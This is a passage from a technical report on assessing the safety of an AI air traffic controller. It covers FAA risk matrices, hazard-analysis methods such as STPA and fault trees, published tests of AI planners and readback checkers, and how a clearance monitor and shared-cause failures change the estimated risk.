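The likelihood of rare events is also hard to measure from operating experience. Pai's braking aid guards against effects that the aircraft safety assessment classed as minor, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that aviation certification aims for a catastrophic failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. One control position operating around the clock would need about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

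More common errors are much easier to measure. If one clearance in 10,000 is wrong, a year of continuous running in shadow mode should produce about 158 wrong clearances. That is enough for a useful estimate of the error rate, if reviewers can recognise the errors and the traffic is representative. Engineers then have to combine this rate with the chance that each later protection fails to calculate the collision rate, often using a diagram called a fault tree.

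When data are scarce, some researchers report how uncertain a rate is. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls for this because reliable components fail too seldom to provide much data. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines imprecise probabilities, which allow a range of values, with a description of how often each kind of use occurs. However, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that when records lack detail, even attempts to use them conservatively can make software look more reliable than it is. A log for an AI controller would therefore need to record what was wrong with each incorrect clearance, as well as how many there were.

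### Falling back on expert judgement

The FAA wants panels to use measured data where they can. When an effect is too rare to have a useful history, they should model it, ideally with observations such as radar tracks. The manual recommends expert judgement only when the panel has exhausted other sources or the operation is so new that no data exist, which could be the case for an AI controller. Even then, complex changes such as new separation standards require quantitative data.

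In its agency-wide order, the FAA ranks judgement below calculation and measurement, because human bias and personal experience give it the largest margin of error. An analysis that rests mainly on judgement may not assign a likelihood below "Improbable", a band that covers 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This limit is generous, because it would still let experts conclude, with no service history, that an AI would cause an accident less than once in a billion flight hours. The ATO manual's passage on expert judgement does not set that limit.

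The FAA has faced this problem before, with drones. The National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) found the agency's process "highly subjective" and its results neither repeatable nor predictable. It recommended quantitative analysis and, where data were too scarce, comparison with similar operations whose risk was already known. For the reference system, a panel could compare the AI's clearances with those that human controllers gave in the same traffic. The panel could learn about ordinary errors this way, but not about collisions, which are too rare under human controllers to provide a useful comparison.

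The same committee thought the FAA was often too cautious. It argued that uncertain risk is not necessarily high risk, and that refusing to approve flights prevents anyone from collecting the data needed to resolve the uncertainty. This argument is stronger for a small drone inspecting a power line than for an AI directing airliners. It is also weaker for the AI because shadow mode could supply much of the missing data.

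### Criticism of the matrix

Even with good estimates, a risk matrix loses information. In the ATO's Remote band, a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ gets the same score as one of 1 × 10⁻⁷, which is 90 times lower. A rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ goes into the next band, although it is slightly higher than 9 × 10⁻⁶.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. They can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example involving fuel leaks. Cox warned that matrices can do worse than chance when more severe effects are less frequent. This tends to be true of air traffic, where near misses are far more common than collisions.

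The people filling in a risk matrix also introduce errors. The oil industry journal JPT lists "centering bias", a tendency to avoid the extreme categories, among the method's known flaws. Cox noted that different users can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

Defenders value the matrix mainly as an aid to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, writes in a blog post that it helps a group stay on track and focus on the largest risks, but he concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Talbot is giving his opinion, and Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

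The FAA defends the matrix similarly in its agency-wide order, which presents it as a communication tool and allows FAA organisations to use other methods for their own risks. For effects that fall close to a dividing line, the order suggests that the team add the probabilities of all the more severe effects and check whether the total crosses the line.

Cox said that users should explain the judgements behind their matrices, but did not call for abolishing matrices. Users can record these explanations in the worksheet's rationale columns. Suppose one expert estimates 2 × 10⁻⁶ near misses per operational hour, which is Remote, and another estimates 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is Probable. A cautious panel would score the effect as Probable and record both estimates, so that the official accepting the risk can see how much the experts disagreed.

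## How do engineers find the ways an AI controller can fail?

A panel can score only the hazards it has thought of. For many changes, the FAA considers a preliminary list of hazards and the worksheet enough, but its manual also describes eight techniques for finding hazards, including what-if analysis, failure mode and effects analysis, and fault tree analysis. Panels may also use a newer technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is not in the manual's table.

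One task, clearing an arriving flight to descend, shows how the four differ. The reference system's AI reads the positions of the traffic, chooses an altitude, speaks the clearance over the radio and checks the pilot's readback.

### Three established techniques

In a what-if analysis, people who know the work ask what could go wrong. What if two flights have similar call signs and the wrong one descends? What if the pilot doesn't answer? What if the human controller speaks to the same flight at the same moment? The method is quick and makes good use of experience, but nobody can tell when the list is complete. Controllers also tend to ask about mistakes that human controllers make, and an AI may make different ones.

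In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst lists each part of the system, the ways it can fail, and how each failure affects the whole system.

| Part | Failure | Effect on the descent clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Radar feed | Stops updating | The AI chooses an altitude using old positions |
| Main computer | Shuts down | The flight gets no clearance |
| Speech output | Distorts a number | The pilot hears another altitude, which the readback may reveal |
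| Speech recognition | Mishears the readback | The AI misses a pilot's mistake |
| Trained model | Selects an altitude in use | Two aircraft converge |

The table is weakest in its last row, which covers the trained model. A radio has only a handful of ways to fail, most of which technicians know, but a trained model could choose badly in any of a vast number of traffic situations, and the table doesn't help the analyst find them. The analyst also examines the parts one at a time, so harmful combinations are easy to miss.

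Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event down to its causes. Suppose the system is in ACT and the unwanted event is a pilot receiving a clearance to an altitude another aircraft is using. For this to happen, the AI must choose that altitude, the monitor must let the clearance through, and the controller must fail to stop it within five seconds. Below the AI's choice, the analyst draws its possible causes, any one of which is enough: outdated aircraft positions, a false altitude from a transponder, or a misjudgement by the model.

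The analyst then looks for the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Most combinations in this tree contain three failures. But if the monitor uses the same transponder altitude as the AI, one false altitude makes both fail. The controller's display shows that altitude too, so even an attentive controller may see no conflict, and the false altitude is then enough to cause the top event by itself. A fault tree can show this clearly if the analyst has noticed that the AI, the monitor and the display share a source.

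### When nothing has broken

Suppose an arriving flight is at 6,000 feet and a departing flight is level at 3,000. A neighbouring controller telephones the sector's controller, and they agree that the departure may climb to 4,000. Neither enters the change in the computer. The AI clears the arrival to 4,000 feet, which looks safe because its data show the departure staying 1,000 feet lower. The monitor finds no conflict for the same reason.

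The AI has worked as trained, and the radar and radio are fine, so a table of failed parts would not include this event. It would appear in the fault tree only if somebody had already thought of it, and the label "misjudgement by the model" would lead engineers to look in the wrong place. A controller doing a what-if analysis might well raise it, since such telephone calls are routine, but the technique itself would not prompt the question.

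Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when no part fails. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as deaths in a collision, and the dangerous states that can lead to them, such as two aircraft losing separation. The analyst then draws the control loops.

For the descent clearance, the AI sends an instruction to the pilot, and the pilot changes the aircraft's path. Radar and the transponder report the new position and altitude back to the AI, and the pilot's readback shows what the pilot heard. The AI uses this information to update its process model, its stored picture of where the aircraft are and where they are going, and then uses the model to choose the next clearance. The human controller is in a second loop above this one, and selects the mode,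 consents to clearances or stops them, and sees the results on the display.

In the third step, the analyst takes each instruction and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Unsafe control action | Example for a descent clearance |
|---|---|
| Not given | The AI leaves a flight at 6,000 feet, where another aircraft is about to cross |
| Given when unsafe | The AI clears the flight to 4,000 feet, which another aircraft is climbing to |
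| Given too early or too late | The AI clears the flight down before it has passed the traffic below |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The AI halts the descent at 5,000 feet, level with traffic that the flight should pass beneath |

The fourth kind is awkward to apply to a spoken instruction, which takes only a few seconds to give, but a clearance stays in force until another replaces it. If the AI has cleared a flight to descend to 3,000 feet, and an aircraft ahead breaks off its landing and climbs to 3,000 feet, the old clearance has lasted too long.

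The analyst turns each unsafe action into a constraint. For example, the AI must not clear a flight to an altitude that any controller has promised to another aircraft. Then the analyst checks each part of the control loop for ways the system could break the constraint, including a process model that is wrong because a report never arrived. That search leads fairly directly to the telephone call. The remedy might be to design the system so that a climb agreed by telephone does not take effect until someone enters it in the computer.

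STPA can also miss the conditions under which a learned component fails. In the eastward landing example, an analyst could write "the AI's way of choosing altitudes is flawed" as a possible cause, but the diagram would not show that the flaw appears when aircraft land towards the east. Engineers would have to examine the training data or test the model to find that out.

"Hazard" means different things in STPA and on the FAA's worksheet. In STPA, the hazard is the loss of separation and the wrong clearance is an unsafe control action, whereas on the worksheet the wrong clearance is the hazard and the close encounter is its effect. "Controller" in STPA means anything that controls something else, including software.

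### What each method found in air traffic

Researchers have compared the methods on the in-trail procedure, which lets a crew flying over the ocean climb or descend past a nearby aircraft on the same track. Without it, one aircraft can block another from climbing to a more efficient altitude, because controllers keep aircraft far apart over the ocean. Onboard equipment shows the crew the distance to the other aircraft. The crew requests the manoeuvre, the controller checks and approves it, and the crew checks the conditions again before starting.

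RTCA, a US standards body, published a safety analysis of this procedure in 2008. The analysis combined fault trees with event trees, which branch forward from an event depending on whether each protection works. Fleming, Spencer and colleagues then applied STPA to the same procedure for NASA in *Safety Assurance in NextGen* (2012).

The RTCA analysts listed six hazards and decided that three had no effect on safety. One of the three was a crew refusing a clearance that broke the procedure's rules, which is what a crew should do. Fleming and colleagues started from five dangerous states and concentrated on one, loss of separation. They identified situations the RTCA analysts had not examined, such as a crew climbing before the controller answers or after the controller refuses.

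The two analyses also treated communication and human error differently. In one RTCA fault tree, data corruption was the only cause of message errors. The STPA analysts added speaking and copying mistakes, and confusion over which of two sources to believe. RTCA converted expert opinion into probabilities, assigning a value below 0.01% to an error described as "very rare". It also assumed that after an interrupted manoeuvre, a crew would see a nearby aircraft and respond properly 80% of the time. The STPA analysts instead wrote requirements, for example that all messages about a request must stay on one channel.

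The comparison favours STPA, but Leveson was one of the people who made it, and they already had RTCA's work to criticise. A more careful team could also have avoided some of the gaps using the same technique. For instance, RTCA's analysts knew that a TCAS manoeuvre could interrupt a climb, but left it out of the fault tree for interrupted climbs. The handling of human error is a more basic weakness. A branch that ends in "the controller misses the error", with a probability attached, does not show a designer why the controller missed it.

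Another MIT analysis examined a tool much like ADVISE, which proposes speeds that a controller may pass on to pilots to space out their aircraft. Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar (2013) assessed that analysis for the FAA in *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results to Support NextGen*. The original analysts had identified 43 unsafe control actions and noticed that the software might not receive headings and other clearances that controllers gave by radio. This is nearly the same gap as in the telephone example.

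Some of the problems were wrong assumptions that controllers might make. A controller could think that the software had checked every proposed speed for conflicts, or that no proposal meant no change was necessary. The second assumption would be especially dangerous in ADVISE, where a controller could take an empty screen to mean that all was well. However, Harkleroad and colleagues could not say how much the analysis added to earlier safety studies of the tool. They worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had a contract with the analysts.

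*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a trial less open to hindsight. Experts from the FAA, NASA and three other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and learned only afterwards which problems had appeared in service. This is better evidence than the in-trail comparison, though Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, the projects were small, and the report's conclusions come largely from surveys of the participants.

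The older techniques can still do better on hardware. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a forward collision avoidance system in which STPA revealed more software errors, while failure mode and effects analysis revealed more component failures. The reference system has many possible faults of both kinds, so a sensible panel would examine the radios and computers part by part and use STPA for the clearances and the coordination between people and software.

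### Objections to STPA

This analysis can take a lot of work. For the speed tool, the 43 unsafe control actions led to nine general constraints, and each constraint expanded into 30 to 60 requirements, or roughly 270 to 540 in total, with many duplicates. Elizebeth and colleagues studied electric air taxi flights between London and Silverstone and found 317 unsafe control actions. They ranked these actions and looked for the causes of only the top 110, which still produced 432 requirements. A second ranking left 124 requirements, 56 of which filled gaps in existing rules or procedures.

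Those 56 gaps suggest that the work was worthwhile, and ranking the actions made it manageable. But the ranking relied partly on experts' estimates of how likely each action was, which brings back some of the guesswork that STPA's developers wanted to avoid. Analysts did not look for the causes of the other 207 actions. Supporters also point out that analysts can trace every requirement back to the action behind it, so they need not start again when the system changes. This would help with a retrained AI, since the control loops would stay the same even if some causes changed.

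A second objection is that STPA gives no probabilities, while the FAA's process requires a likelihood for each effect. Harkleroad and colleagues reply that STPA was never meant to provide them. Probabilities are very hard to estimate when several control loops affect one another, so an analyst using STPA tries to prevent every scenario instead of guessing how often each will happen. This is a fair reply for finding hazards, but it doesn't help a panel that has 400 requirements, a limited budget and a risk matrix to fill in. The reviewers therefore recommended adding STPA to the FAA's process, mainly for early design work, rather than replacing the process with it.

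Critics also say that the results depend on the analyst. The reviewers found the early steps largely repeatable, but the step from causes to requirements was more improvised, and a different team might have written different requirements. They noted that every practical technique depends on the people using it. Thomas and Van Houdt advise including a facilitator who has led large STPA projects, usually for years. They wrote that, as of 2024, FAA staff had too little experience with STPA and the agency lacked specific criteria for judging an STPA analysis.

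The Lincoln Laboratory reviewers were not sure that STPA adequately covers complicated mental errors, such as those people make when supervising automation. This is the most serious doubt for the reference system, because APPROVE and ACT both depend on that supervision.

### Failures between the AI and the controller

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to examine more closely how people and autonomous systems interact. Their example is a hypothetical AI that recommends a landing order to controllers. The idea came from an incident in December 2023, when a flight had declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner.

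Engineers draw the human controller and the AI as two loops, each of which observes, interprets, decides and acts. Wherever information passes between the loops, they work through a list of ways the exchange could go wrong. For example, the recommended landing order may keep changing while the controller reads it, or the controller may be unable to understand it or take too long to do so.

The analyst then traces each problem forward to its effects and back to its causes. For example, controllers who often cannot make sense of the AI's advice may start to ignore it, or may accept it without understanding it. The advice may be confusing because traffic is near the edge of the AI's operating envelope, or because the model reacts strongly to small changes in its input.

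The same thing could happen with a descent clearance. Suppose the system is in APPROVE, and the AI proposes 4,000 feet, then 5,000, then 4,000 again as the measured speed of a crossing aircraft fluctuates. Each proposal is safe when it appears, but if the proposal changes every 20 seconds, the controller may approve one that the AI has just replaced. None of the four unsafe control actions describes this well, because the problem is the sequence of proposals.

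Larwood and colleagues suggest adding software that damps small fluctuations, and monitoring for odd patterns of acceptance, such as a controller who approves everything. However, damping could delay a change needed for safety. Their paper is a worked example with no trials on controllers, so it shows where to look for problems but not how often they occur.

### Sorting the failures into four hazards

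These techniques produce far more entries than a panel can usefully put on separate worksheets. The panel can start grouping them with the FAA's distinction between an equipment loss of function, in which a service is unexpectedly unavailable, and a malfunction, in which the service continues but is inaccurate or less trustworthy. The distinction matters because the two can differ in severity, as the manual's examples show.

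| Service | Loss of function | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Position of aircraft in flight | Minimal to Major, depending on backups | Major |
| Identity of aircraft in flight | Minor | Major |
| Bad weather information | Minimal | Major if it misses bad weather, Minimal if it gives a false warning |
| Safety alerts | Major | Minimal, for false alarms |

As with the glide slope, a malfunction is usually at least as bad as a loss. Alerts are the exception in the table, where false alarms are rated less severe than a loss of alerts. That rating may be too lenient, because controllers who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly to a real alert.

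In the reference system, a wrong clearance is a malfunction (H1), and a failed radio link is a loss of function (H2). A missing clearance belongs in H1 if the AI was running and could have sent one but didn't, and in H2 if the AI had shut down or couldn't transmit. The FAA warns that equipment failures may not be traceable to a loss of separation, and tells panels to address losses of separation independently. H1 therefore has to include cases like the eastward landing, in which all the equipment works.

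Wrong data (H3) are harder to classify because they can also cause a wrong clearance (H1). Suppose a transponder reports 5,000 feet when the aircraft is at 4,000, and the AI clears another flight to 4,000. The false altitude belongs in the cause column for H1, but it also needs its own worksheet because the protections are different. TCAS is a control for many H1 cases, but it relies on the same reported altitude. If the panel listed the false altitude only under H1, it might credit TCAS with preventing a collision that TCAS could not detect.

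Wrong data could also lead a human controller working alone to make the same mistake. The FAA's warning against dividing hazards does not apply here, because the controls clearly differ. But the panel must avoid counting the same near miss twice when it estimates likelihood. The telephone example also belongs in H3, because both the AI and the monitor used an outdated record of the departure's clearance.

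Declining performance (H4) also leads to wrong clearances, and each one may look exactly like an H1 error. The hazard is that errors become more common than the panel assumed when it scored H1. Engineers can't detect this from a single clearance, so they have to compare the AI's record over weeks or months.

The panel would then open four worksheets:

- **H1, wrong clearance:** the AI issues or proposes an unsafe clearance, mistimes one, or withholds one that an aircraft needs, although its data and communications are sound. This is a malfunction.
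- **H2, lost communication:** the AI, the controllers and the pilots cannot reach one another, or the AI stops working. This is a loss of function.
- **H3, wrong data:** the AI works correctly on false, missing or out-of-date information, which may also defeat the protections. This is a malfunction of an input.
- **H4, declining performance:** the AI's errors become more frequent as traffic, procedures or equipment change. This is a gradual malfunction.

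## What if the AI issues a wrong clearance?

H1 covers the six kinds of mistake listed in the table, and a protection against one may not work against another. H1 includes misheard clearances because the radio link is working when they happen.

| Form | Example | Protection to add | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into conflict | The AI clears a flight to 4,000 feet, where another aircraft is level | The monitor projects both paths and blocks the clearance | Conflict alert, TCAS |
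| Below safe altitude | The AI clears a flight to 2,500 feet where the minimum is 3,200 | The monitor compares the altitude with a terrain map | Low-altitude alert, terrain warning on airliners |
| To the wrong aircraft | A turn meant for Flight 132 goes to Flight 123 | The monitor tests the clearance on the aircraft it names, and software compares the call sign in the readback | The crew may question it |
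| Impossible to fly | The AI tells an airliner to lose 6,000 feet in 6 miles while slowing down | The monitor applies limits for each aircraft type | The crew can refuse |
| Late or missing | A turn comes 20 seconds late, after the aircraft has flown another nautical mile | Each clearance expires after a few seconds, and the monitor also checks current paths | Conflict alert, the controller |
| Correct but misheard | The AI says 4,000 feet and the pilot hears 3,000 | Software compares the readback with the clearance | Conflict alert, low-altitude alert |

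A wrong clearance may come from the planner that chooses it, the language model that words it, or the speech recognition that transcribes the pilot. Researchers have tested all three, but few of the tests give an error rate per clearance.

### Errors in choosing the clearance

Developers often train AI planners by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulated traffic. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) points out that these simulations often assume perfect information and aircraft that can manoeuvre freely. A planner trained this way might order a descent that a real airliner cannot make, or leave no time for a crew that responds slowly. Some planners produce a stream of tiny heading changes, which would give pilots far too much to do. Planners that follow written rules are easier to inspect, but a standard manoeuvre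 can solve one conflict and cause a worse one a few minutes later.

Published results for learned planners are hard to use in a hazard analysis. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) reports the shares of simulated runs in which the AI's aircraft comes within 10 kilometres and within 200 metres of another. The agent in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) can only change aircraft speed. A panel for an approach sector would need the number of errors per clearance, including clearances for turns and descents, judged against a separation limit of 3 nautical miles.

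*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test by NATS, which provides much of Britain's air traffic control. NATS ran two AI agents on the simulator exercises it uses to examine trainee controllers. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient paths, so neither is a learned component. Each agent handled three 30-minute exercises in an invented en route sector and sent its instructions directly to the simulator instead of speaking them.

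Neither agent lost separation, but both failed on safety. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. Controllers ensure separation by giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the wind changed, a pilot responded slowly or the controller said nothing more. After its developers revised the rules, Hawk passed in the three other areas tested but failed on safety again.

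Both agents would have scored perfectly on a simple count of lost separations, so the panel should ask what a study counted as an error. The sample is also far too small to measure an error rate of one in 10,000, since 90 minutes at the reference system's pace would contain 270 clearances. NATS keeps the exercises confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the traffic was.

Some designers might use a language model as the planner. *AirTrafficGen* (2025) tested how well ten language models could write traffic scenarios in which no aircraft interacted, with ten scenarios per test. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at four of the five scenario lengths and averaged 0.1 interacting pairs at the longest. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, averaged 1.0 to 1.7 pairs and did no better than random placement at the two longest lengths. Writing a scenario in advance is easier than directing live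 traffic. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), untuned models steering small drones in a simulator had many near-collisions, although further training reduced them.

### Errors in wording the clearance

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova et al., 2026) tested nine language models as the controller for one light aircraft touring San Francisco Bay. In each run, a model replied to 36 recorded transmissions from the pilot, and 540 runs with different models and settings produced 19,440 replies. Another model, GPT-5.5, then graded the 4,500 replies closest to what the real controller had said.

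On a five-point scale, the replies averaged about 4.1 for handling call signs but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 2.86 for correctness. A human expert regraded 180 replies more leniently, giving them an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5, the original grader. The expert also rated correctness the weakest area, but could see GPT-5.5's grades, which may have influenced that judgement.

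The test gave the models no radar data, so they often could not have known the right instruction. In the reference system, the planner would supply the heading or altitude, and the language model would only have to word it. Stronger models have also appeared since. But wrong clearances that sound professional would still matter, because pilots are less likely to question them.

The models also made up wind and air pressure readings. They began adding these unprompted after they were given the real controller's earlier replies, which included such readings. Pilots set their altimeters by the pressure reading, so an error of 0.1 inches of mercury would put an aircraft about 100 feet too high or too low.

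The researchers tried to prevent mistakes by writing stricter prompts, the instructions given to a model before it starts, but the strictest prompt did worst. Models using it started answering "Roger" repeatedly, and in one case a model missed a required handover to another facility as a result. Most of the decline disappeared when the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, because each bad reply had made another more likely.

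Enforcing the limits in software would be safer for the reference system. The planner would send a call sign, an instruction and a value to a simple program, which would insert them into a phrase from an approved list. The language model could not then add a wind reading or change a number. However, the list would not cover unusual requests from pilots, so the AI would have to pass those to the human controller.

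### Errors in hearing the pilot

Readback software extracts the call sign, the instruction and the value from the clearance and the pilot's readback and compares them. It should accept harmless differences. In an example from *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026), a pilot leaves out the airline's name but repeats the new radio frequency correctly, and the software finds no error.

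Even written instructions are hard for AI models to interpret reliably. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 controller instructions from the United States and Europe. Without worked examples, GPT-5.4 did best, extracting every action and its required details from 44% of the instructions. Strict marking explains some of the failures, since a model could lose credit for attaching a correct heading to the wrong part of an instruction.

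The researchers also constructed 1,000 readbacks, 700 of which contained an error. Six models without special training correctly judged 71% to 79% of them, although calling every readback wrong would have scored 70%. After training on similar cases, three small models reached 93% to 95%, but they still rated 6% to 8% as less serious than they were. Missing conditions were especially hard to catch, such as when a pilot told to climb after passing a certain point reads back only the climb.

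Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested a readback checker on 1,140 exchanges from transcripts of Chinese radio traffic. Real errors are scarce, so they created most of the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones. The checker classified 91% of the exchanges correctly, compared with 26% for a method using fixed text rules. The checker put about 24 of the 268 incorrect readbacks in the wrong category, though it may still have flagged some of these as another kind of fault. In one exchange, the pilot repeated heading 330 as "30" and call sign 118 as "1118". A smaller classifier inside the checker accepted this readback, but the full checker caught both errors.

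Both test sets contained far more errors than normal radio traffic, which makes false alarms look less troublesome than they would be in practice. Assume for illustration that one readback in 100 is wrong, and that the checker catches 91% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the correct ones. With 180 clearances an hour, it would raise about nine false alarms and catch fewer than two actual errors. The AI could ask the pilot to repeat the message after each alarm, but that would take up time on a busy frequency.

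A pilot can also read a clearance back correctly and then do something else. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares what people say with what the aircraft do. It turns radio messages and radar tracks into a list of timed facts, such as an instruction to descend, a readback eight seconds later and the start of the descent 12 seconds after that. It then tests the list against rules with deadlines.

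The rules gave the expected result in all 1,495 constructed situations. On real traffic, the complete system had an F1 score of 0.85 out of 1, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms. The difference suggests that most mistakes came from interpreting the messages and tracks, not from the rules.

### How the monitor checks a clearance

The monitor proposed for the reference system would act earlier, before the AI transmits. It could work like this:

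1. It receives the clearance as data and confirms that exactly one aircraft on the frequency has that call sign.
2. It compares the new heading, altitude or speed with the limits for that type of aircraft, and with a map of minimum altitudes along the new path.
3. It projects the aircraft's path as if the crew obeyed, and projects the paths of nearby aircraft from their movements and existing clearances.
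4. It checks whether any pair will be less than 3 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically at the same time.
5. It repeats the test with a slower pilot, different winds and no further instructions.
6. It releases the clearance for a few seconds if every version is safe. Otherwise, it blocks the clearance and tells the controller why.

The geometry is simple. If **s** is the other aircraft's position relative to the flight, and **v** is its relative velocity, the time until the two are closest horizontally is:

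t = −(**s** · **v**) ÷ (**v** · **v**)

A positive answer means that they are converging, and a negative one means that they are moving apart.

Suppose a flight is heading east at 180 knots, and the AI proposes a clearance for it to descend from 6,000 to 4,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute. Another aircraft is level at 4,000 feet, heading west at 180 knots, 12 nautical miles ahead and 2 to the north. They are closing at 360 knots, so in two minutes they will be at their closest, 2 nautical miles apart and both at 4,000 feet. The monitor therefore blocks the clearance. It would allow a descent to 5,000 feet.

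The test with a slower pilot catches less obvious problems. Suppose instead that the flight must descend beneath an aircraft at 5,000 feet, which will come within 3 nautical miles in 2 minutes 10 seconds. The descent takes two minutes, so a prompt crew would reach 4,000 feet with ten seconds to spare. A crew that started 20 seconds late would lose separation. Hawk's assessor would presumably have objected to this clearance even if the crew responded promptly.

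Kent and colleagues use similar simulations within their planner, Mallard, which is designed to project traffic up to an hour ahead and test what would happen if communications failed for 15 minutes. They have so far tried it only in simplified en route scenarios. A test inside the planner is useful but not independent. The monitor needs its own software because one mistake in the planner's simulation could lead the planner to choose a bad clearance and then approve it.

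Simple rules also make the monitor easier to verify than the learned planner. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes the verification of several aerospace monitors, including one that uses this kind of calculation to keep drones away from other aircraft.

Wider safety margins would catch more bad clearances but also block more good ones. If the monitor wrongly blocked 1% of clearances, nearly two aircraft an hour would not get an instruction on time, and the controller would have to deal with each of them quickly.

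### What the monitor cannot detect

A monitor that checks only proposed clearances will not detect when the AI fails to propose one. The monitor must therefore also project the current paths of the aircraft and warn the controller if any aircraft needs an instruction. Conflict alert already does something similar, but it projects them only a short way ahead.

The monitor also cannot detect a wrong clearance that passes its safety tests. If a turn meant for Flight 132 goes to Flight 123 and is safe there, the monitor will allow it, and Flight 132 will continue without the turn it needed. Unless the monitor has weather data, it can also allow a heading that passes the terrain and separation tests but takes an aircraft into a thunderstorm.

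An error can also occur when the approved clearance is converted to speech. The monitor might approve 4,000 feet and the speech software might say 5,000. A separate speech recogniser could catch this by transcribing the AI's transmission and comparing it with the approved clearance. The pilot would already have heard the mistake, but there would usually be time to correct it.

False radar tracks and agreements made by telephone can mislead both the AI and the monitor. The monitor may also lack information about a TCAS advisory in the cockpit, and such an advisory can make a reasonable clearance dangerous.

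### When the controller and TCAS disagree

The Überlingen collision in 2002, described earlier, shows how this can happen. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the airliner to descend. Seven seconds later, the airliner's TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The controller did not know about either aircraft's advisory and repeated the instruction to descend.

The monitor might well have approved the controller's first instruction, because the cargo jet was level at the time and sending the airliner below it looked like a way to separate them. The TCAS advisories could also have worked if both crews had followed them. The danger arose because the airliner's crew followed the controller while the cargo crew followed TCAS.

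Because an active TCAS advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, software that checks whether a crew is complying needs data showing which came first. Luvini and colleagues reconstructed the Überlingen accident from the official report, and their software flagged the departure from procedure before impact. However, their reconstruction included the TCAS advisories. US controllers normally learn of an advisory when a pilot reports it, and at Überlingen the cargo crew's report came only about 13 seconds before the collision.

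If an aircraft near another one unexpectedly climbs or descends, the AI should therefore treat this as a possible TCAS manoeuvre, even if nobody has reported one. It should stop giving instructions to that aircraft until the crew says the conflict is over, and should not tell the other aircraft to climb or descend. When a conflict is less than a minute away and neither aircraft seems to be manoeuvring, a turn would be safer than a climb or descent, because TCAS gives only vertical instructions.

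### How a shared cause changes the fault tree

A wrong clearance goes uncaught in ACT only if the AI makes the error, the monitor misses it, and the controller fails to stop it. Assume that the AI gets one clearance in 10,000 wrong, as before, and that the monitor misses one error in 1,000, compared with one in 100 in the earlier example. Assume also that the controller misses one in ten, although the actual rate depends on how well people can supervise automation.

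If the failures are independent, the rate of uncaught wrong clearances is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁸ per clearance

Now suppose that 1% of the AI's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them. For example, the developers might have used the same faulty code in both programs to predict how aircraft turn.

| Type of AI error | Rate per clearance | Chance the monitor misses it | Chance the controller misses it | Uncaught per clearance |
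|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cause (99%) | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Shared cause (1%) | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 10⁻⁴ | | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total rate of uncaught wrong clearances is 11 times higher. If each clearance counts as one operation, the likelihood moves from Extremely Remote to Remote. If the rate is measured per operational hour, as the FAA requires for a system it buys, it rises from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the likelihood moves from Remote to Probable. At a position that runs day and night, the average interval between uncaught wrong clearances falls from 63 years to about six.

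Making the monitor better at catching errors that have a separate cause would hardly help. Even if it missed only one in 10,000 of them, the total would still be about 10⁻⁷ per clearance. Reducing the share of errors with a common cause from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total to 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the common cause also misled the controller, the total would rise to about 10⁻⁶.

These are rates of uncaught wrong clearances, not of collisions. Most of these clearances would not send an aircraft close to another one. When one did, the crew or TCAS might still prevent a collision.

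### The completed worksheet for H1

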